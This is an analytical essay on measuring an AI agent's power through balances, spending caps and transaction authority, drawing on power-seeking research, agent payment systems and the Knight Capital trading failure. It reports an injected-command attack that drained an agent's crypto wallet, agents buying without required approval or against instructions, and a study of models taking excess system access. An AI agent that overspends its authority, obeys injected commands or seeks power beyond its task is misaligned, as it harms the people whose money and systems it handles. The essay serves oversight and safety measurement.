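# Money and Spending Authority as a Measure of an AI Agent's Power

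## What does it mean to measure an AI agent's power in money?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or making payments, to complete a task with little step-by-step human direction. Most current agents consist of a large language model connected to tools such as a browser, a code interpreter, or a firm's accounting software. Someone states a goal in ordinary language, and the model plans the steps and carries them out. Agency comes in degrees. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post by Peter Denton on the Bank of England's staff blog, uses four criteria for it from earlier work by Chan and colleagues. A system is more agentic the more it works without explicit instructions, acts without a human in between, behaves as if it had a particular objective, and plans over long periods.

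AI agents increasingly handle money. Some have cryptocurrency wallets, and others pay through card networks on a customer's behalf. These transactions leave records of the sums involved, so money is an obvious candidate for measuring how much an agent could do, which is otherwise hard to quantify.

Power is the capacity to bring about a wide range of outcomes if one tried, whether or not one ever does. A treasurer who could empty the company account has that power all year, even in weeks when she pays only the electricity bill. Philosophers call this view of power dispositional. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) adopt it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, where they describe power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A list of past payments can therefore badly understate an agent's financial power, because much of that power lies in payments it could have made but did not.

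### Why safety researchers care about resources

The argument for limiting an AI system's power starts from the observation that resources are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, listed acquiring resources and using them efficiently among the drives to expect in advanced AI systems, including systems with harmless goals. A chess-playing robot, for example, has a use for money because money buys faster computers, which help it play better.

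Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "power" to mean roughly whatever is useful, in a particular environment, to many different agents with many different aims. Power can be pictured as the number of options an agent has, since having more options makes it more likely that one of them suits the agent's purposes. Carlsmith's list of useful resources starts with money and also includes material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labor and social influence.

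The same work explains why power deserves attention separately from bad behavior. Suppose a grid-control system is meant to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to cut one off during certain storms. People may suffer, but the harm is limited to what the system already controls. If the system instead responded to the storm by breaking into other computers for extra processing power, the problem would be worse, because the amount of harm it could do would be growing.

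*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes a later step. Thorstad grants that money helps with a great many goals, but says it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that something would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. This seems right, and it means that a measure in money could be evidence of an agent's means but not of its motives.

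But an agent's means matter even when its motives are harmless. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports that an attacker inserted commands into AIxbt, an agent that held cryptocurrency, and got it to send over $100,000 worth. The agent's own ambitions don't explain this loss, which was capped by how much money the agent could move.

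### The exact measures, and where they stop working

Researchers have exact definitions of power. One is empowerment, which comes from information theory and measures, in bits, how strongly an agent's choice of action now determines the state of the world later. A robot locked in a cupboard has almost no empowerment, because it will still be in the cupboard however it moves.

Turner, Smith and colleagues proposed a different measure, called POWER. It is the average, across a range of possible goals, of how well the best possible plan would do at each goal from the agent's present position, excluding any credit for already being in that position. Their first illustration is "Money is power", since money is useful for many goals.

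An agent's attainable utility for a goal is how well it could do at that goal if it pursued it from now on. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses this measure to restrain an agent. The agent loses points whenever an action changes its attainable utility for a set of side goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost every goal.

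These definitions work in theory and in very small worlds. Computing POWER requires a complete list of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It also requires a weighting of the possible goals, which affects the result. Turner and colleagues note that a weighting that rewards only a dead-end state gives that state the most POWER. *Conservative Agency* avoids the need for a full list by letting the agent learn from experience, but each trial took 6,000 rounds on a small grid, with five possible actions and at most 20 steps a round. For an agent with a browser and a bank card, nobody can list the states of the economy or restart it thousands of times to see what else the agent might have achieved.

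Counting options can also overstate an agent's power, even where the sums are possible. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with a large set of harmless internal states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. With enough of these states, the trap scores at least as high as rooms where the agent could do something real. Thorstad uses the example to challenge predictions about how agents will behave, but it raises an equal problem for measurement, because options that differ only trivially still count.

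Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried to measure the power of language-model agents directly in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their estimates closely matched exact values in two toy games, a five-by-five grid and a disk-stacking puzzle with 81 configurations. They also tested agents on simulated websites. In one test, they removed an agent's automatic login to a shop's administration pages, so it had to find and enter the username and password itself. The estimate rose when the agent entered valid credentials and stayed low when it entered wrong ones, so the method can detect an increase in power as it happens. Song and colleagues say that scaling the method to more complex environments remains an open challenge, and that it misses influence over what other agents believe and decide. It also measures the actions an agent tends to take, which may fall well short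 of everything it could do if it tried.

### Four tests for a proxy

When people can't measure a quantity directly, they use a proxy, which is a more easily recorded quantity that stands in for it. A good proxy for power would pass four tests. It should rank agents correctly, so that the agent with the higher reading is the one that could do more. It should rise and fall as power does. It should be easy to record. It should also be hard to game, whether by the agent or by the people who answer for it, because they have a reason to try when the reading matters.

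A sophisticated measure can still fail. Song and colleagues ran three sizes of the same model on a customer-service test with retail requests, and their estimator ranked them in reverse order, with the smallest highest. All three did very badly at the task, but the smaller models made up invalid tool commands, and the estimator counted the variety of error messages that came back as influence on the world. Money has a different weakness as a measure, because it misses power gained without a payment. In the login test, an agent that finds the password gains control of a shop's back office, but no payment is made.

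### Why money is a strong candidate

Money still has several advantages as a measure. It is fungible, so any dollar can replace any other, and it can buy computing time, advertising or an hour of someone's labor. It comes in one unit, so we can compare agents that do quite different jobs, which is hard to do with passwords or friendships. A payment usually leaves a record with both the payer and the payee, so a false entry in one record won't match the other.

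Most payments also pass through a small number of banks, card networks and payment firms. Denton describes financial activity as quantifiable, concentrated, detectable and excludable, meaning that a few institutions can see and refuse a transaction. The same properties make advanced chips a useful point of control over AI training. Denton wants to use them to govern agents, but the first three are just as useful for measurement.

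Cryptocurrency weakens the case but does not defeat it. On most blockchains anyone can read the amounts and addresses, as Marino and Juels explain, but the addresses are pseudonyms, and mixing services can make it hard to trace money between them. An observer may therefore know exactly how much an address holds but not which agent controls it or how many other addresses that agent has.

Payment records also reliably capture only trade, which is just one way an AI system might get resources from others. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's own site, lists trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder.

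### Balance, spending limit and transaction authority

How much money an agent has can mean its balance, its spending limit or its transaction authority. For example, an agent that orders supplies for a dental practice might pay from an account containing $40,000. This is its balance, the money an account or wallet holds at a given moment. The bank caps the agent's card at $500 a payment and $2,000 a month. These caps are spending limits, which can apply per payment, per period or in total. The practice also lets the agent buy only gloves, masks and cleaning products from two named suppliers, and requires the manager's approval for purchases above $200. These rules set its transaction authority, which is what it may buy, from whom, for what purpose and with whose approval.

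If the practice deposits another $400,000 and changes nothing else, a survey of balances would show eleven times as much money, but the agent could do nothing new. If the bank raises only the monthly cap, to $20,000, the agent can buy ten times as many gloves. If the practice drops only its list of goods and suppliers, the agent can rent servers, place advertisements or hire a freelancer, all within $2,000 a month. This last change widens the agent's reach the most, but it doesn't affect the balance or the cap.

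Authority is also the easiest of the three to overstep. Denton recounts how a Washington Post journalist's agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without first asking the journalist to confirm. The approval rule failed, and there was no spending cap or shortage of funds to prevent the purchase. Marino and Juels report that an agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 worth of cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. When nothing else caps a payment, the agent can spend up to its full balance.

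### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

Researchers have scored artificial agents on wealth before. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan and colleagues, 2023) consists of 134 text-based games in which a player chooses among written options, and its scenes are labeled for deception, harm and power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world and measures it through four sources: physical energy, money, effects on others' well-being, and social influence. Each scene has a score for each source. A player's power is the sum of all four scores over every scene the player passes through, averaged over several playthroughs.

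This recipe gives the four sources equal weight, which in effect sets an exchange rate between money and social influence without justifying it. The total also covers only the route the player took. A character who could have seized the treasury but didn't gets no credit for having had the option, so the score is closer to a measure of power used than of power available.

Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games, scaling scores so that a player choosing at random gets 100. An agent trained only to win points scored 151 on money and 164 on power overall. A version with an "artificial conscience", a penalty on harmful choices during training, scored 113 on money and 106 on power. Two agents built on LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, stayed within three points of 100 on both. The five players rank in the same order on money alone as on the full power score. This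 mildly supports using money as a proxy, but money is one of the four things in the full score, and three of the five players scored so close together that their order means little.

Some later work still relies on the benchmark's labels. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automatic detector of misbehavior, found that annotation quality and a bias toward options in certain positions limit how well the detector can perform. In one pair of options, the labels flag taking a mid-afternoon nap for power but not posing as a rich guest. *SYNC* (2026) scores a model's answers separately for wealth and power, from 1 for refusing the wealth or power to 5 for accepting it without raising any concern. These scores measure attitudes expressed in text, so a model with no money could still score a 5.

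In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) studied permissions on a real operating system rather than wealth in stories. They put seven frontier models in charge of an isolated Linux machine and looked for cases in which a model took more access or resources than its task required. Money appears in their categories only as an example, the diversion of funds to buy cloud credits. Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent per model. These rates are evidence of what models are inclined to take, but little evidence of how much a model could do with what it already has.

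### Morriss on power and its means

The political philosopher Peter Morriss argued, in Keith Dowding's summary, that reducing power to resources commits the "vehicle fallacy" of mistaking the means of a power for the power itself. This objection applies to people as much as to machines. Money is such a means. It lets an agent bring something about only if someone will sell, the rules allow the agent to buy, and the agent can use what it bought.

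Morriss also distinguished ability, which is what someone could do in suitable conditions, from ableness, which is what they can do in their actual conditions. An agent that knows how to negotiate a server contract still has that ability when its account is empty. Money adds to its ableness, but only if the hosting company will do business with the agent.

Dowding replies that reducing power to resources need not be a fallacy if one measures the resources in the right way. For money, that plausibly means taking into account what rival buyers hold, what is for sale, and what the agent has permission to buy. The dental practice's $2,000 a month can buy gloves under one set of permissions and hire a worker under another, so a record of the amount alone would miss this difference.

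## How do AI agents get money, and what is recorded?

The money an AI agent spends belongs to someone else. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats this as delegation, in which a person or institution remains the legal principal and software carries out the transaction. An agent "has" money only in the sense that it can initiate payments from someone else's funds, and the arrangement behind those funds determines which payments it can make.

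In late 2026, an AI agent can get access to money in several ways. Its owner can fund a wallet with stablecoins, which are digital tokens that aim to keep the value of a dollar. A company can issue the agent a card, or a customer can approve each purchase. Two protocols, which are shared technical rules that any firm can adopt, work alongside these arrangements. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a customer has authorized, and x402 lets software pay as part of an ordinary web request.

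| Arrangement | Who owns the funds | Who sets the limit | Where a payment can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin wallet (Circle, Fireblocks) | The person or company that funds it | The owner | At the wallet provider, or when the balance runs out |
| Company card (Mercury, Stripe Issuing) | The company | The company | At the card issuer, when the merchant requests payment |
| Approval of each purchase (Stripe Link, ChatGPT Wallet) | The customer | The customer, one purchase at a time | At the customer's phone or browser |
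| Signed mandate (AP2) | The customer | The customer, in the mandate | At any merchant or payment firm that checks the mandate |
| Pay-per-request (x402) | Whoever funds the paying wallet | The wallet's owner, since x402 sets no limit | At the wallet provider |

### Wallets, cards and approvals

An agent can use a wallet without holding the keys to it. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, splits the key that signs payments into two shares and shows neither to the agent. The owner can cap how much USDC leaves the wallet each day or month and list the addresses the agent may or may not pay. Circle also screens every transfer against sanctions rules before submitting it to the blockchain.

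Fireblocks, a digital-asset custodian, has a similar system for companies. A customer moves USDC into a vault reserved for one agent or one team's agents, and the agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment. Fireblocks advises keeping the balance small and topping it up on a schedule, because the balance limits what the customer can lose if someone takes over the agent. The balance matters more here than it did for the dental practice's agent, whose card had its own caps.

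Cards keep the money in the company's account. Mercury, a financial technology firm for businesses, launched cards for agents in August 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) describes how a person creates a virtual card, which the agent then uses without needing approval for each transaction. The company sets the budget and chooses the merchants and spending categories. Mercury declines anything outside those rules, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said that people had already been manually giving agents ordinary virtual cards. Company ledgers therefore probably include some agents' purchases on cards that nobody labeled as an agent's.

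Stripe, the payments company, sells businesses the parts to build their own version. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, lists single-use cards, permissions for each card, and fraud checks when a merchant requests the money. Stripe also offers consumers a stricter arrangement through its Link wallet. The customer first gives the agent access to the wallet. To buy something, the agent sends a spend request explaining the purchase, and the customer approves or rejects it. Link gives the agent a one-time card or payment token only after approval, and can restrict it to a particular amount, currency and merchant.

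ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, also requires approval. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents never see the customer's card details, and every purchase needs a security check. The customer reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). OpenAI first offered the wallet to US Pro subscribers.

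An agent that needs approval for every purchase can't spend anything alone, though it chooses what the customer sees, which gives it some influence over what they approve. The need for approval every time may not last. Hill says Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and decide when an agent can act without further approval, and Steele reports that OpenAI also wants agents to have more control eventually. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, welcomes the change and argues that an agent that needs approval every time is just a faster checkout button. When a customer turns approvals off, the agent's spending power will rise sharply even though the balance stays the same.

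AP2 instead records the customer's instructions and approval in a cryptographically signed mandate that others can verify. Wagman points out that a valid signature doesn't prove that the agent chose well. She imagines a family's agent with a $5,000 vacation budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Each payment is authorized and each merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but the family gets a trip it didn't want.

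### Limits in the prompt and limits in the payment system

A customer can also write a limit, such as "Spend no more than $50", into the prompt, the text given to the model. The model may well follow it, but nothing else stops the payment if it doesn't. The model might misread the instruction, or an attacker might insert text that overrides it, as with the commands that drained AIxbt's wallet. A limit in the payment rail, the system that carries and records the payment, doesn't depend on the model because separate software refuses any amount above the cap.

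According to Fireblocks' documentation, its x402 agent has no cap on a single payment or on total payments over a day or month. The agent can check that the vault holds enough money, but only to avoid signing payments that would fail. If the vault has the funds, the agent pays whatever the merchant asks, unless a rule set at Fireblocks by the company using the agent forbids it. Those rules still apply if an attacker controls the computer the agent runs on, and the company can require two people to approve any change to them. The agent's software also has some optional safeguards, such as a list of permitted merchant websites, which Fireblocks presents as an additional layer of defense.

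*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 377 problems that developers reported in open-source projects for agents that use blockchains. The most common complaint was missing security controls. Projects that responded to authorization failures separated the power to sign payments from the rest of the agent and added permission or confirmation checks.

The two kinds of limit should count differently in a measure of power. A limit written in a prompt mostly shows what an agent will try to do, not what it could do. An agent with $10,000 in an uncapped wallet and an instruction to spend no more than $50 still has $10,000 of spending power. If the wallet provider refuses payments above a total of $50, the agent has $50 of spending power, provided it can't change the rule or get another card.

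A payment system can enforce only what it can check, such as whether an amount is under a cap or a payee is on a list. It usually can't enforce instructions like "buy this only if the client confirms the order" or "look, but don't buy", so these parts of an agent's transaction authority often exist only in the prompt. A cap on each payment also doesn't prevent many small payments from adding up to a large one.

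### Banks and retailers that restrict agents

Like owners, banks set limits on agents. In October 2026, several large US banks restricted agents that other companies run. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citigroup does not let these agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, though customers can still share read-only information with certain providers. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents from client accounts. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the country's biggest banks deny access to agents that use a customer's login.

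Bank of America's stated reason is that it wants to establish who is liable when an AI-authorized payment goes wrong, and it believes a human should approve money leaving an account. The banks also have a commercial interest. Albu notes that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

Retailers' rules for agents vary more. Walmart planned to launch Agent Profiles in November 2026. These let customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or approve every order. Home Depot will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Some other retailers ban agents, Steele reports. Some sites also block agents by accident, and OpenAI tells businesses that want to accept ChatGPT Wallet to make sure their websites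 and fraud systems don't mistake a customer's agent for an unwanted bot.

Because of these restrictions, a balance or card limit can overstate what an agent can buy. An agent with $2,000 on its card might be able to spend only $50 at Walmart and nothing at a shop that refuses agents, but its owner's records would show $2,000 in both cases.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a shipping company asks its agent whether freight rates from Rotterdam have risen this week. The agent has a Fireblocks vault and finds a data service that charges five cents a request through x402.

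1. The agent asks the seller's server for this week's rates.
2. The server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms: five cents in USDC, payable to a particular blockchain address.
3. The agent checks that the vault holds enough USDC and asks Fireblocks to sign an authorization for the transfer.
4. Fireblocks compares the request with the company's rules, which might include a cap per payment, a cap per day and a list of permitted recipients. Above a certain amount, the rules can also send the request to a manager's phone. This one is small enough to pass, and Fireblocks signs.
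5. The agent repeats its request to the seller with the signed authorization attached.
6. A facilitator, which is a service that handles settlement for the seller, verifies the authorization. It then submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee, known as gas.
7. Five cents move from the vault to the seller, and the server sends the freight rates.
8. The blockchain keeps a permanent entry for the transfer. The facilitator stores its own entry with the payment's status, amount, asset and transaction identifier.

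The employee who asked about freight rates never approved the purchase and may not know about it. Nobody can reverse the payment, because transfers of this kind are final.

A card would have been a poor fit for this purchase. Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments is 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, so the fee would have been about six times the price of the data. Jin and colleagues note that card payments also commonly take one to three business days to settle. The fee and the delay don't matter much for a $60 pair of shoes, and the customer keeps the right to dispute the charge. For these reasons, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* predicts that both systems will survive, with cards used for consumer-sized purchases and stablecoins for tiny payments between machines.

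### What the record contains

The blockchain entry for the freight data shows the amount, the time, and the paying and receiving addresses. The signature proves that the holder of a particular key consented to the payment. A card record shows much the same information, with a card number and a merchant in place of the two addresses. Finance staff can match the company's records against the facilitator's to account for each agent's spending without relying on the agent's own reports.

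The entry doesn't include the question about Rotterdam, so it doesn't show the purpose of the purchase. It also doesn't show what the purchase made possible. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that agents paying through x402 buy up-to-date information, answers from more capable AI models, and automated checks of software for security flaws. At the same price, these purchases would leave nearly identical entries, although a list of security flaws could let an agent do far more than a table of freight rates. If the auditor can identify the seller, the seller's business gives only a clue to the purchase's purpose and effects.

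It's also hard to tell who or what decided to pay. The facilitator appears on the blockchain as the sender, so an investigator has to recover the payer from the signed authorization (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*). Even then, one operator may control many wallets. Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?* that a simple hourly script leaves the same record as an agent that reasoned before deciding to buy. Public registries let people declare that an address belongs to an agent, but most don't.

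Card purchases have a related problem. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a customer tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer accepted the order because the agent held a valid access token, which the customer may have granted weeks earlier for other purposes.

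Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that would appear in every company's records and point to a signed statement of what the customer allowed. Before accepting a purchase, the retailer would check it against that statement. AP2 already provides some of this, since its records can show the customer's approved limits in a dispute, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. It would not expressly require those records to be linked across companies.

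### How much agents are spending

Blockchains are public, so outsiders can count x402 payments, which they can't do with card payments. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 in May 2025, and most of the measured activity is on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. Grigera Naón reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis put the running total on Base at over 138 million payments by the third quarter of 2026, up from roughly 1,500 in the middle of 2025. More than 87 percent were for less than ten cents.

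Most of these payments probably don't come from agents buying things from strangers. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026, tracing where the money came from and where it went afterward. In 21 percent of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64 percent went between wallets that appeared linked, for example by an unusual shared source of funds. Some of those may be a legitimate platform's internal bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence of independent customers. The remaining 15 percent went to someone outside the payer's group.

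Ling and colleagues also ruled out 54 percent of the dollar value as fictitious, which leaves at most $20.3 million in genuine trade. They could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. The true figure lies somewhere between those two amounts.

The number of payments is far too easy to inflate to be a good proxy. The facilitator pays the network fee, so an operator can make millions of payments to itself at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000.

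Hodge, writing for the analytics firm TRM Labs in September 2026, tried to isolate agent spending from $52.7 million in x402 payments made across three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The tests assume that agents pay varying prices while scripts pay the same price repeatedly, which Hodge acknowledges could miss agents that do one job and use one service. Even so, this is the most direct estimate of agent spending among these counts, and it is a small fraction of the headline total.

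Other counts differ mainly in what they filter out. Visa and the data firm Artemis put x402's volume at $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions by April 2026, after removing the test payments and self-dealing they could identify. The average is about 14 cents per transaction, although Visa's article describes it as a fraction of a cent. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments on Base, worth $639,049, in the 30 days to early August 2026. They did not try to separate genuine trade from other payments.

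These totals leave out the flights, groceries and office supplies that agents buy with cards, and one such purchase can be worth more than a thousand x402 payments combined. The x402 figures also leave out money that agents hold but haven't spent. We therefore can't conclude from these small figures that agents as a whole control little money.

Balances would be harder to inflate than payment totals by moving money in circles. A dollar that passes through twenty wallets adds twenty dollars to the payment total but only one dollar to total balances, because it is in only one wallet at a time. A researcher adding up agents' balances would still have to know which wallets belong to agents.

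## How much could an agent spend before anyone stopped it?

An agent's exposure is the most it could pay out before someone notices and stops it. Exposure depends on the balances of the wallets and cards the agent can use, how fast it can pay, which caps apply to it, and how long its owner takes to step in. Knowing every balance is therefore not enough to calculate it.

### Calculating exposure

Let T be the time from an agent's first unwanted payment to the moment someone stops it. The agent's exposure is the smallest of three amounts:

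- its balance, plus any credit it can draw on, plus any money it receives during T
- the number of payments it can make in T, multiplied by the cap on each payment
- the number of periods that T touches, multiplied by the cap for each period

A payment has to satisfy every constraint, so the tightest one determines how much the agent could spend before anyone stopped it. If the agent has no cap of a given type, the calculation omits that line.

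Suppose an agent has $5,000 and can make one payment a minute, each capped at $200. Its owner checks the account after eight hours. The agent could spend all $5,000 before then, because 25 payments would empty the account and it has time for 480. With a larger balance, it could spend up to $96,000 in those eight hours under the same cap.

Suppose the owner sets up an automatic top-up from a company account containing $250,000. The agent's balance is still $5,000, but it can draw on $255,000 in total. The per-payment cap is now the tightest limit, and the exposure rises to $96,000. Adding a daily cap of $1,000 cuts the exposure to $1,000, or to $2,000 if the eight hours cross midnight, because the agent can then use two days' allowances.

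A daily limit may not reset at midnight in the owner's time zone. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, daily and monthly limits on its cards reset at midnight UTC, which is late afternoon in California. An agent that goes wrong there at 3 p.m. could use up two daily allowances by early evening. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent payments, avoids this by applying its daily cap to the total spent in the previous 24 hours.

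T is hard to know in advance, so a cautious owner would assume the longest gap between checks. The gap from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday is 64 hours, enough time for 3,840 payments. With the automatic top-up and no daily cap, the agent could spend the full $255,000. With the daily cap, it could spend $4,000, because the gap includes parts of four calendar days.

Money coming in matters mainly for agents that sell things. If an agent running an online shop starts with $5,000 and takes in $3,000 in sales during the eight hours, it could spend $8,000, provided the caps allow it.

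Agents can rank differently depending on whether they are compared by balance, per-payment cap or exposure. The three agents below can each make one payment a minute, and none has a daily cap. The advertising agent can also draw on a $250,000 account through automatic top-ups.

| Agent | Balance | Cap per payment | Exposure if checked after 8 hours | Exposure if checked after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
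| Buys data | $40,000 | $50 | $24,000 | $3,000 |
| Books travel | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Buys advertising | $1,000 | $200 | $96,000 | $12,000 |

The agents rank in a different order in each of the four columns. The advertising agent has the smallest balance and by far the largest exposure. Checking every hour instead of every eight hours moves the data agent from second place to last, though the agent and its money are unchanged. Exposure is therefore partly a measure of supervision, which makes it harder to record than a balance. An owner who wants to report a low figure can also claim to check more often.

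### How long it takes to stop an agent

Reported incidents suggest that T varies widely. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon spent $1.8 million on an AI coding project that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is about $12,000 a day, a small sum for a company of Amazon's size.

The loss can be large even when T is short. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which an accounting agent at a financial firm failed to format a corrupted record and kept trying to fix it. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software and ran up about $50,000 in charges, with no attacker involved. The average call cost a little over $3, so a cap on individual payments would have helped only if it were very low. Cloud services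 also commonly bill after use, which the formula counts as credit, so an agent can spend heavily with no balance at all.

Automatic top-ups have also caused trouble on a smaller scale. *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software firm Maxio, wasted $1,000 over a weekend on tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models. The agent's wallet charged his card another $1,000 each time it ran out, according to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026). A survey of balances would never have found more than about $1,000 in that wallet.

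*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, drawn from public bug reports for 21 projects that developers use to build agents. The largest loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for overruns, so the collection shows that the problem recurs across projects but not how common it is. Loss figures also understate how much money was at risk, since an agent that wasted $2,150 before someone stopped it might have been able to waste much more.

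### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

One of the best-documented cases of runaway software with access to money predates AI agents. On August 1, 2012, an error in an automated trading system at Knight Capital, a US broker, led to a loss of more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

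The system, called SMARS, took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the market until it had filled each one. In late July, Knight installed new code on the system's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that flag started the old function when they reached the eighth server. Power Peg had originally stopped once an order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares without retesting Power Peg. The function now kept sending orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded.

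SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more in shares than it had bought. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single trade would probably not have stopped them.

Knight did have a $2 million limit on the total position in the account that collected these trades, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the limit.

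Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but staff generally didn't review messages of that type. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

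T therefore includes both the time it takes to notice a problem and the time it takes to find a way to stop the payments. The case also shows that the exposure formula should include only limits that actually block spending. Using Knight's $2 million limit would have produced an estimate that was far too low, because orders could continue after the account passed it.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which it adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The thresholds apply to total orders, both for each customer and for the broker itself, so a thousand small orders count the same as one large order of equal value.

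The rule also requires brokers to have controls that block individual orders if they have an unreasonable price or size or appear to be duplicates. The SEC found that Knight had violated both requirements. Knight's monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, so it couldn't prevent an order that would break a threshold. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

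The broker Matrix Executions (2022) discloses an aggregate threshold that caps the total value of a client's orders each day. Once the client reaches the cap, the firm rejects any order that would increase the total, and the limit resets overnight. This resembles a daily cap on an agent's card, but it applies to orders rather than card payments.

Some brokers still rely too much on separate controls without considering them together, according to *Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the organization that oversees US brokers. The page also describes firms with poor procedures for changing thresholds during the day, including for making sure that temporary changes end. An agent's owner could similarly raise a cap for one large purchase and easily forget to lower it.

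### Leverage

An agent that can trade may control far more money than it pays out, because leverage lets it use borrowed money to hold a larger position than its own funds would allow. If an agent deposits $5,000 with a broker that allows positions of up to 20 times the deposit, it can control $100,000 of shares. If their price then falls by 1 percent, the agent loses $1,000, a fifth of its deposit. A 5 percent fall wipes out the deposit. If the price drops faster than the broker can sell the shares, the agent's owner may owe money as well.

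Short selling creates a similar problem. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. The sale raises the seller's balance at first, but the possible loss has no fixed limit because the share price can rise to any level.

The exposure formula covers payments, so assessing a trading agent also requires a figure for the size of the positions it could build. The Market Access Rule addresses this by setting thresholds for orders, since an order can create a large position before much money has moved.

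Large positions can also affect people who have no dealings with the trader. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made up over half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. Knight's $460 million loss does not measure its considerable power to change the share prices of 37 companies.

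### Why checks on single payments don't limit the total

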